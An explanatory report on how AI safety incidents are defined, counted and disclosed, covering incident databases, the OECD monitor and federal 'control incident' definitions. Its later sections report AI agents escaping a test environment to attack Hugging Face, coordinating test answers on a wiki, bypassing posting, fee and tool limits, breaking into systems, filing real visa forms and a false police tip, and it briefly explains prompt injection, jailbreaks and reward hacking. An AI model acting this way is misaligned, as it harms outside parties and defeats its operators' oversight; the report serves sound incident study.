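# AI safety incidents: how they are counted and reported, and how safety standards differ between developers

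## What counts as an AI safety incident?

An AI safety incident is, loosely, an event in which an AI system harms someone, comes close to doing so, or acts outside the limits its operators set. Volunteers, international bodies, governments and AI companies keep records of such events, but they define them differently. An event can appear in one record and be missing from another only because the definitions differ, so the definitions need to be explained before the counts.

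One entry in the AI Incident Database, a public archive that volunteers help run, concerns a patient in Australia. At her first appointment with a urologist, she agreed to an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. The scribe reportedly added a false claim to her medical record that she used psychedelic mushrooms.

This is an AI incident in the sense that most definitions share, because the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. If the urologist had spotted the sentence and deleted it before anyone relied on it, this would have been a near miss, an event that created a real risk of an incident but stopped short of one. A laboratory might also have found the program prone to inventing drug use before it was used with any patient. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy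 countries, would call that an AI hazard, because harm could plausibly have followed but did not. It would be a different case if the scribe had been an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter, and had emailed the notes to her employer unprompted. US federal agencies now use the term "control incident" for cases in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set.

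### Harm, near harm and hazard

The AI Incident Database has the shortest definition of an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives it as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". The paper describes this definition as "eventy", meaning that a risk doesn't count until something has happened. Two years after the database's public launch, its review queue had filled with submissions that described a danger but no event. Editors now file those as "issues".

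In the definition, "alleged" means that the editors record what public sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. "Implicated" sets a fairly low bar for causation. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. If not, the system is implicated, even if people and institutions share the blame. The harm need not be serious. A court filing that a lawyer later corrected can qualify, but a chatbot outage that only annoyed users does not.

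Atherton and McGregor count an event as a "near harm" only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. A case counts if a fraudster clones a relative's voice and a bank employee stops the victim's transfer, or if a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not count, because the safeguard worked as its designers intended. The rule is harder to apply to the medical scribe, because the editors' notion of an AI "system" can include human operators and workflows. They also normally leave out errors that never get beyond private drafting. If a urologist catches the false sentence during her routine check of the notes, the error would probably not be added to the database.

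The OECD draws its main line between actual and potential harm. Drawing on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, defined an AI incident as an event, or series of events, that leads directly or indirectly to at least one of these harms:

- injury or damage to people's health, including mental health;
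- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The rights category includes reputational injury to a person and disinformation, and the property category includes financial loss. A serious AI incident involves the same categories of harm but at greater severity, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means, and they accept that small incidents can add up to a serious one.

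The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to any of the listed harms, which includes near misses. It would therefore count the voice-cloning fraud that the bank employee stopped as a hazard, provided the victim came to no other harm, whereas the AI Incident Database counts it as an incident. The OECD's hazards also include AI-related risks that have not yet produced any event, which the database would classify as issues. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor keeps the same wording and uses language models to sort press coverage into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

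As of July 2025, there was no consensus definition of an incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). That paper counts near misses as incidents, as the database does.

### Control incidents

In October 2026 three US agencies published a definition of an incident that does not depend on harm. They were NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), which develops technical standards, the intelligence agency NSA (the National Security Agency), and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), which helps protect civilian networks. The definition appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because an executive order directs them to (ExecutiveGov,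 *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

Under one definition, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator used to limit the task or keep humans in charge. It can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts whether or not anyone outside is affected. A control near-miss is an event that fell short of such an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

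The same month, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed an episode that fits the definition of a control incident well. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Under the OECD's definition, the episode is at most a hazard, because it is hard to identify any harm.

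Older definitions fit control incidents poorly. In US federal usage, a cybersecurity incident is something that happens to a system or its information. In a control incident, according to NIST, NSA and CISA, the AI system is the source. The two can overlap, as when an agent breaks into another company's network, but an agent can also make an unauthorised payment or contact a stranger without compromising any computer. Anthropic and Microsoft had both told NIST that the existing definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

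The new definition leaves room for judgement, so two companies could reasonably disagree about whether the same log shows a control incident. The agencies do not define what makes an action "significant", and they leave severity scores to future work. The operator's limits may also be implicit, so an agent can break a rule that nobody wrote down.

| Term | Actual harm? | Deployed system? | Affected outsider? |
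|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, Atherton and McGregor | Not needed; near harm is enough | Not strictly, but errors confined to testing normally stay out | Needs a harmed or nearly harmed party, not expressly an outsider |
| Incident, Perset and Aranda | Needed | Not needed; training a model can already infringe copyright | Needs one of the listed harms, not expressly to an outsider |
| Serious incident, Perset and Aranda | Needed, and serious | Not needed | As for an incident |
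| Hazard, Perset and Aranda | Not needed; plausible harm is enough | Not needed | Not needed |
| Control incident, NIST, NSA and CISA | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Control near-miss, NIST, NSA and CISA | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

The last column makes a large practical difference. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga estimates that about half of the known cases from mid-2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions in training or testing reached an outside party. If he is right, counting only cases that affected an outsider would miss the other half.

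### Misuse, failure and agents that exceed their instructions

Underneath these definitions sit three quite different kinds of event, and "AI incident" can mean any of them.

Misuse is when a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. The AI Incident Database has an entry on a Florida man arrested on suspicion of turning photographs from social media into sexual images of women without their consent. The image tool may have worked as designed. In a failure, nobody intends harm, but the system gets something wrong in ordinary use. The medical scribe is an example, as is a legal drafting tool that invents a precedent which a lawyer then includes in a court filing. In the visa applications case, the operator gave an agent a legitimate task, and the agent exceeded its instructions by taking a consequential step that nobody had asked for.

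NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, similarly separates cyberattacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST may divide its incident-response guidance into the same two categories, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

Some incidents fit more than one category. An indictment reportedly describes how a man used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack on children in Zürich. That was misuse, but anyone who thinks the chatbot should have refused will also consider it a failure. In slides on incident response, NIST lists "reward hacking" as a malfunction, alongside invented facts and flattery that encourages delusions. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task as literally specified while defeating its purpose, and an agent that does this may well also exceed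 its operator's limits. Atherton and McGregor treat their own categories of misuse, failure and security as aids to analysis that can overlap.

The federal definition deliberately separates prompt injection and jailbreaks from cases where an agent exceeds its instructions, although they look similar. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. In a jailbreak, someone words a request so that a model drops its restrictions. In both cases, a person told the system to do what it did. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore treat actions that result from a prompt injection as "instructed" and do not regard them as the primary cause of a control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reduces the test to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

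The distinction matters because a single tally would make a wave of attacks look like a change in how models behave on their own. A successful injection is evidence about an attacker and about how well the system resists manipulation. When an agent files real visa forms after its practice page breaks, that is evidence of what agents do without outside pressure.

Mitiga's executive calls the exclusion a blind spot, and he has a point about outside victims, since a company loses the same data whether or not an attacker told the agent to delete it. But his complaint is about who gets warned and protected, and a separate record of injection attacks would address that without blurring the definition. Mixed cases are harder to classify. An agent might start on an attacker's instruction and then go well beyond it, and the phrase "primary cause" gives little help with such an event.

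A control incident also does not prove misalignment, which is model behaviour that departs from the goals, instructions or limits its developer intended. The definition of a control incident covers only what an agent did, whatever the cause. According to the same TechRadar article, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to operational failures and faults in the software around the models. In some tests, the models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the machines had a live internet connection. A model that acts on a false description of its surroundings can do real damage without trying to escape its limits.

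### Counts and rates

Even with a settled definition of an incident, judging how dangerous a system is to use requires knowing both the number of incidents and the exposure, which is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure.

The number of incidents can rise while the rate falls. Suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot in one year, and 100 of them lead to an incident. The next year, there are 200 incidents in 30 million conversations. The count has doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third, from 10 per million conversations to about 6.7, because use grew faster than incidents did.

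Both figures are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. An agency deciding how many investigators to hire needs the count, because there are twice as many cases to investigate, while someone deciding whether to rely on the chatbot needs the rate. Aviation has long used rates to measure safety. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in air-travel deaths per passenger mile since 1970. The raw number of deaths fell by much less, because people now fly many more miles.

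The choice of exposure measure can even reverse the answer. Suppose that in the invented example the number of users stayed the same and each talked to the chatbot three times as often. Incidents per conversation would have fallen by a third, but incidents per user would have doubled. Neither measure is wrong, but a claim that AI is getting safer or more dangerous means little without a unit, such as users, conversations, miles driven or test runs.

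Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, hold most of the exposure figures for control incidents during training and testing (laws set their own thresholds for who qualifies as a frontier developer). A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is the document it publishes with a model, describing test results and safeguards. Some system cards include the share of test runs in which a model overstepped its instructions, which is a rate for the developer's chosen tests and not for everyday use.

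## How do public databases count incidents?

Most published figures on AI incidents come from two collections. Editors of the AI Incident Database read documents that people submit and decide which events get an entry. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to gather news articles and language models to select which events to include. The MIT AI Incident Tracker labels the AI Incident Database's entries by cause, type of risk and severity, and collects no incidents itself. AIAAIC, a separate repository that also includes controversies, plays a smaller role.

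### From a court filing to Incident 1558

On 9 April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated legal errors. The filing is now Incident 1558 in the AI Incident Database, and the database's editing guide uses it as an example.

An entry starts with a document, which anyone can submit. It can be a news article, a court filing, a regulator's notice or, if nothing better exists, a first-hand social media post. The submission form has fields for the document's title, author, publication date and full text. Editors may cut adverts and menus from the text but may not paraphrase it, because it is the evidence for the entry. Atherton and McGregor call the document a "report" and distinguish it from the incident, which is the database's own short account of what happened.

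Next, an editor searches the existing entries by name, place and case title to check whether the event is already there. If it isn't, the editor decides whether the event fits the database's definition of an incident. The Sullivan & Cromwell motion meets the definition fairly easily because the errors reached a court.

The editor then writes a title, a description of about 500 characters and four lists: who built the system, who used it, who was harmed and which products were involved. In a case like this one, the law firm goes in the list of users, whom the guide calls "deployers". Titles include words such as "reportedly" or "allegedly" until a company admits the event or a court establishes it.

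Editors prefer to date an incident by the day the harmful event happened, then by the day harm first occurred. If they can establish neither, they use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then that of the first public report, and as a last resort the publication date of their main source. Atherton and McGregor give the erroneous motion as an example of good evidence, because a court filing carries its filing date. Incident 1558 is therefore dated 9 April, although the editors added it sometime between May and July, according to *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly review of new entries (Atherton, 2026).

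These dates affect any yearly total based on event dates. The same batch of entries includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, in which police allegedly relied on facial recognition. Adding it would have raised a count for 2021 by one, five years after the event. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the database's annual figures, warns that the numbers for past years keep changing.

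Editors attach later coverage to the existing incident instead of creating a new one. If a second newspaper writes about the motion, or a judge sanctions the firm, they add the new report to Incident 1558. In September 2024 the archive held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or roughly four reports per incident, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

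A single incident number can cover very different amounts of harm. Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake over harmless images, and a Taiwanese romance scam allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Each counts as one incident, but two sets of apparently AI-generated airport videos from Kosovo have separate numbers. One set showed diaspora voters supporting the politician Albin Kurti, and the other showed them opposing him.

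The editors have rules for what counts as one incident. A campaign can be one incident if the same people used the same tools for the same purpose. Separate victims, dates or methods usually call for separate entries, provided sources document each one independently. Editors may record both a campaign and one event within it if each is worth finding on its own, but they are not supposed to create an entry for every post or victim. The label "variant" is for a new event in which the same system causes similar harm for similar reasons, though editors can still give the event its own number if merging it would hide a different place or set of people.

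So the total is the number of episodes that an editor thought worth recording separately, not the number of victims or harmful outputs.

Editors can also revise entries. According to the August title of Incident 1558, the firm "reportedly" filed the motion. In the October edition of the guide, Atherton and McGregor offer a model title for the same event that names the bankruptcy case and omits "reportedly". Editors can add later developments to an entry's notes, correct the lists of companies and merge duplicates. After a merger, the retired number redirects to the surviving entry, so the highest incident number may slightly overstate how many entries exist.

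Outsiders can check much of this work. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to the submission queue, reports that may have problems, and a chart of the reporting lag, which is the time from the date of an incident to the publication of the first report about it.

### From a court ruling to an entry in the OECD monitor

An entry dated 13 November 2026 in the OECD's monitor, *AIM*, describes a Warsaw court's ruling that a company had used an AI-generated imitation of the voice actor Jarosław Łukomski in advertisements without his consent. The monitor classes this as an AI incident. According to the OECD's published procedure, no human editor takes part in that classification.

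The process begins with Event Registry, a news service that handles more than 150,000 articles a day. Event Registry groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and tags it with topics. The OECD takes the about 1,000 events a day that have an AI-related tag, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car". It receives a story like the Warsaw ruling as a group of articles with a short summary.

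A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads the summaries and removes events that seem to have nothing to do with incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then repeat these steps on the text of each article, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. For example, an event whose summary points to an incident is labelled a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard. If none of the articles describes an incident or a hazard, the event is removed.

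Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and the people affected. The software gives it three articles from different outlets, chosen by each outlet's ranking in its own country. The Warsaw entry lists reputational, economic and human-rights harm, with workers as the affected group.

The last step is a check for duplicates. The software converts each new summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the ten existing summaries closest to it and uses o3-mini to check whether any of them matches the new one. If none does, the total goes up by one.

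This process runs daily and covers events from the previous one to four days. The OECD chose that window to catch the peak of media coverage, and it says that articles appearing later will probably become a separate event. An editor at the AI Incident Database would attach the Warsaw ruling to the entry on the advertisements, but in the OECD monitor, a ruling that arrives long after the advertisements can become a separate incident.

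The OECD does not verify the press reports, and its models can label poorly supported claims as incidents. One entry covers a claim that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 replaced most of a company's software developers. The OECD monitor labels it an incident because the account describes job losses, even though the monitor's own explanation describes the information as "unverified and anonymous". The AI Incident Database also records allegations, but an editor has to judge whether at least one source adequately supports the event.

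Each entry in the monitor shows the model's reasoning, so readers can see what it counts as an AI incident. In November 2026, an outage took down Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and its AI assistant Copilot for over 12 hours. Microsoft denied that AI had caused the outage, but the model labelled it an AI incident because Copilot was among the affected services. The outage would probably fail Atherton and McGregor's causation test.

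The monitor also counts hazards, which broadens its coverage further. Its hazards include a Federal Reserve report in which market participants named AI as a leading financial risk, a warning from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at a summit in Dublin, and an Indian contract for intelligence satellites. Of the 16 entries at the top of the monitor in mid-November 2026, 11 were incidents and 5 were hazards. That is a tiny sample, but it shows why a combined total from the monitor isn't a count of harmful events.

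The OECD's description of its monitor's method may be out of date. It gives the daily output as around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and as 30 on average in another. It also describes three classes, but the reasoning shown with recent entries refers to "complementary information" and "beneficial use" as well. Before November 2024 the OECD used older machine-learning techniques, and it has been relabelling the earlier events with the current method, so the earlier counts can also change. It plans to take direct submissions and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, so that the monitor no longer depends on the press alone.

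### What the MIT tracker adds

An incident number doesn't reveal whether someone caused the harm on purpose, or how bad it was. For that, many people turn to the MIT AI Incident Tracker. A language model reads the reports attached to each entry in the AI Incident Database and assigns labels from five schemes:

- cause, meaning whether a person or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment;
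- one of seven broad risk domains, such as discrimination or malicious actors;
- one of 24 narrower subdomains, such as fraud and targeted manipulation;
- severity, with a separate rating for each kind of harm;
- the risk tier into which the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, would place the system.

According to the AI Incident Database, the early version of the tool made two requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for every incident, the first of which produced a summary and a list of harms. This approach is attractive because few people have time to read thousands of reports, and because researchers can relabel the whole archive whenever they adopt a new scheme.

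MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of how well language models label incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read the reports on 10 incidents and labelled them independently, using the same instructions as the models. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on joint labels. MIT compared the labels from eight language models with these joint labels, and used the reviewers' agreement with each other before the discussion as a benchmark.

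For cause, domain and subdomain, MIT counted how often two sets of labels matched. Severity and legal risk are rated on ordered scales, so a small disagreement should count less than a large one. For these, MIT also used quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic whose penalty grows with the square of the gap between ratings. A three-step gap, such as 1 versus 4, carries nine times the penalty of a one-step gap. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

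The two human reviewers' agreement score was 0.31 on severity, conventionally considered only "fair", and 0.56 on the EU risk tiers, considered "moderate". Several models matched or beat the human benchmark on severity, domain and cause without any changes to their instructions. The models did badly on the EU tiers, with four of the eight doing worse than chance. MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations and suggest five clarifications. With all five, Opus 4.6 met the human benchmark on every scheme.

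This is limited support, because the two people agreed only "fairly" about severity, and matching that level of agreement is not a demanding test. The comparison also slightly favors the models, because they had to match a settled answer, while each human had to match another person's first attempt. A settled answer probably contains fewer individual mistakes, which makes it easier to match. The sample is also very small. With only 10 incidents, a single changed answer moves the match rate by 10 percentage points on the schemes with one label per incident.

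MIT treats differences of one or two incidents as noise, and it acknowledges that it refined the instructions on the same 10 incidents it later scored them on. When it ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 gave the same label 94% of the time on average, and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 only 69%. The tracker still ran on Claude Sonnet 4 at the time of the pilot. MIT plans to relabel the whole archive with a better model and to run a larger study, with some incidents held back for checking.

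The cause and domain labels matter most for how the totals break down, and the models did comparatively well on them. The severity labels are more doubtful, mainly because the human experts couldn't agree on them either.

### AIAAIC

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) covers public disputes as well as incidents, and includes automated systems that not everyone would call AI. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), credits AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor with laying the groundwork for documenting incidents. But each project built its own classification system, and CSET found that their conflicting definitions make comparable research difficult. Entries in AIAAIC's repository therefore can't simply be added to another database's total. In a survey of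 existing efforts, CSET found only two organisations that actively collected AI incidents through reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs.

### The totals up to late 2026

The best-known annual figures come from the 2026 AI Index, a statistical report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the Index lists 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%.

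The same article says the OECD monitor's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, after averaging above 300 over the preceding months. The monitor added more entries in that peak month than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. Help Net Security calls the OECD's entries incidents and doesn't mention that the monitor's headline total also includes hazards. An average of just over 300 a month is about 10 a day, which fits the lower of the two daily figures on the OECD's method page. The higher figure would mean about 900 a month.

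More recent figures for the AI Incident Database come from its own numbering, which had reached 1828 on its home page by 16 November 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers the new entries from August to October 2025, and Atherton's roundups of February and May 2026 cover the next two quarters.

| When editors added the entries | Incident numbers | New numbers |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
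| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 |

The last row covers three and a half months, and the other rows cover three months each. The table counts entries by when editors created them, and many entries concern older events, so these figures don't belong in the same series as the 233 and 362. At least 47 of the 148 entries created from May to July describe events dated before 2026.

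In mid-November 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the highest number in the AI Incident Database. Most of that gap is presumably because the OECD monitor searches the world's press automatically and includes hazards, while the AI Incident Database relies on a small group of editors.

### What the totals consist of

Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of the reported incidents in the AI Incident Database, according to MIT's tracker. Before 2023, the most common systems included self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation. Time found that incidents involving deepfake video have since outnumbered those involving these three combined. Its comparison excludes the sexualised images of real women and minors that users made with xAI's Grok after an update in late December 2025.

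Many of these incidents are intentional. MIT found that the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share caused by people rather than AI systems. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also made up a growing share each year. According to Time, reports of malicious use have increased eightfold since 2022, mostly because of scams and disinformation.

Over the same years, the share of incidents that MIT attributes to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen. In these cases, a system wasn't good enough at its task or broke down under unfamiliar conditions. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer cases. A category that fell from 30% of the 233 incidents in 2024 to 20% of the 362 in 2025 would still have grown slightly, from about 70 to about 72. (The percentages are invented.) MIT describes the patterns in its data as indicative because they rest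 on voluntary reports and automated labels.

Atherton, one of the editors, sorted the 148 entries from May to July 2026 into ten themes.

| Theme | Entries |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political and civic influence | 25 |
| Errors in legal, policy, news and other formal records | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Synthetic sexual images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation, including fakes without a fraud motive | 12 |
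| Chatbots and self-harm, delusions, violence or harmful content | 11 |
| AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse | 11 |
| Public authorities, civil rights and automated decisions | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

The themes that consist mainly of fake or manipulated media (scams, political influence, sexual images and the identity group) account for 76 entries, or 51%. This is close to MIT's "around half", even though a person sorted the entries here. The comparison is approximate because these themes include a few other cases, such as chatbots that wrongly dismissed authentic war images as fake or unrelated.

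Atherton warns against treating the themes as a measure of how often incidents occur. In the political group, for example, 14 of the 25 entries concern Kosovo because he went back through local coverage after seeing reports of manipulated media around the country's election. He found earlier cases that the international press had mostly missed.

Many failures still involve no malicious intent. Cases in the formal records group mostly involve invented citations and quotations, and include the Sullivan & Cromwell motion and a South African government white paper that reportedly cited fictitious sources. Physical failures include a Waymo robotaxi that reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and a delivery robot that crashed into a Chicago bus shelter after failing to detect the glass. The chatbot cases tend to involve much graver allegations, including suicides and planned attacks.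 Time reports that incidents in this area rose in 2025, while those involving AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell.

OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts incidents and hazards into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks whether each theme's share of media coverage rises, falls or fluctuates. Those shares measure press attention to incidents and hazards together, so they aren't directly comparable with MIT's.

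Events inside AI companies barely appear in the AI Incident Database, whose editors normally leave out errors confined to testing. MIT found that no more than a few percent of incidents in any year came before deployment. The editors do include tests that affect outsiders. In Incident 1828, the testing firm Trajectory Labs was running AI agents in safety evaluations in late October 2026. The agents interacted with the staff and website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, on one occasion without Epoch's approval or prior notice. The account on the database's home page came from Epoch AI, which published its own incident report in November.

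## How do incidents at AI companies become public?

When an agent misbehaves during a test inside an AI company, there is usually no news story or court filing for the public databases to pick up. Outsiders learn of it only if a victim notices, a researcher finds traces, an employee talks to a journalist or the company decides to publish. All four happened in 2026, after delays of a few days to several months.

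### How the 2026 cases came to light

The best-known case became public through its victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July it disclosed an attack on its systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). While taking a cybersecurity test, the agents had escaped the environment meant to contain them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI treated this as a conventional security breach and disclosed it publicly the next day.

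An earlier episode took much longer to become public. On 24 May, OpenAI's agents began writing to DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They used it as a message board to pass each other answers to timed test questions. SiliconANGLE reports roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher". A moderator noticed the traffic in June and started deleting pages, and the agents posted backups. On 21 June, visitors using OpenAI's network addresses browsed the site, and the editing stopped the next day.

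The public heard nothing for another ten weeks, until researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published them on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the episode a day later, after Reuters had reported it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that unnamed OpenAI employees who had known about the wiki for weeks told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but this does not fully address the employees' claim about executives.

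OpenAI disclosed the security breach within a day but kept the wiki incident to itself for weeks. It said it had classified the two differently. Security breaches went through an incident-response process, while OpenAI treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and wrote about it in system cards and research publications. It considered the wiki incident another example of behaviour it had already described there. It is believable that an event like this could be missed when two departments divide the work this way, but people who run a wiki would not learn that agents were filling it with posts from a system card that describes a model's tendencies for researchers. In early September, OpenAI said it was still notifying other parties that its models had affected in less significant ways.

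Outside researchers can find only what agents leave in public view. The wiki was an unusually good source because it kept a history of the pages its moderator deleted. In another case, the research lab Transluce recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

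Public evidence of an incident may not look like an incident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that was competing to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. Under the competition's rules, results were to be posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, so the model got around its restrictions and posted them there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and probably took it for an ordinary contribution. Six later record-setting entries cite it. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 20 July, after it had paused the model's internal use, added safeguards and restored limited access.

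Anthropic found most of its known cases by reviewing its own records. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to be offline, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left them connected to the internet, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. In one of the three cases, an unreleased model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was a real organisation.

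These incidents were partly failures of test design, but Anthropic later concluded that the models had contributed too. It identified two recurring problems. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic had described milder forms of both problems in system cards, and it considered the new cases more serious.

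On 9 October Anthropic published a second batch of cases, including the visa applications one of its models had filed on a live State Department website. Its report sorts the cases into four types: exploiting basic software flaws, submitting forms, getting around requirements for tokens or fees, and getting around limits on Anthropic's own web tools. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples. One model ran commands on a university's server after a public analysis tool there returned an error. Another should have stopped before the last step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. In two cases a model obtained public data without paying the fee, once while an Anthropic researcher was using it for work rather than during a test.

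Anthropic left most of the affected organisations unnamed, at the request of some of them. Philadelphia's police department identified itself in a press release on the morning of 9 October, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, and its case became the most widely reported in the batch.

The model in that case, Claude Haiku 4.5, was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. It submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic's instructions barred steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to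 deceive anyone, but it says further analysis may change its view.

Anthropic said that the October cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than its earlier ones. The police agreed about the impact, since their website had flagged the tip as spam and it never reached the unit that vets tips. But in a statement quoted in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), they said their safeguards did not make it any less serious for an AI system to pose as a person with knowledge of a homicide. Both positions are reasonable, and they show why a developer's own rating shouldn't be the final word on an incident's severity.

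The remaining routes are less well documented. Google confirmed an incident in September after press coverage. Meta disclosed one of its own incidents, though The Indian Express reports that Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened. Government evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute publish results from their own tests, which can reveal how a model behaves before its developer releases it.

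### Two delays, measured

The Philadelphia police said the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip was unacceptable. The dates make it possible to separate the delay in detecting from the delay in reporting. The table compares this case with one at OpenAI, whose agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI knew of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September.

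| Stage | False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | Medicare portal (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 July | 18 June |
| Company knew | 28 September, 72 days later | August, 44 to 74 days later |
| Company told the authority | 7 October, 9 days after that | 10 September, 10 to 40 days after that |
| Total from event to notice | 81 days | 84 days |

The ranges for Medicare cover the whole of August. Anthropic published the Philadelphia case on 9 October, two days after telling the police and 83 days after the event.

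The total delays are almost the same, but in Philadelphia nearly nine-tenths of the delay came before Anthropic knew anything had happened. If Anthropic had called the police within an hour of finding the tip, the delay would still have been 72 days. The split is less clear for Medicare, where OpenAI may have taken anywhere from 10 to 40 days to report the access once it knew.

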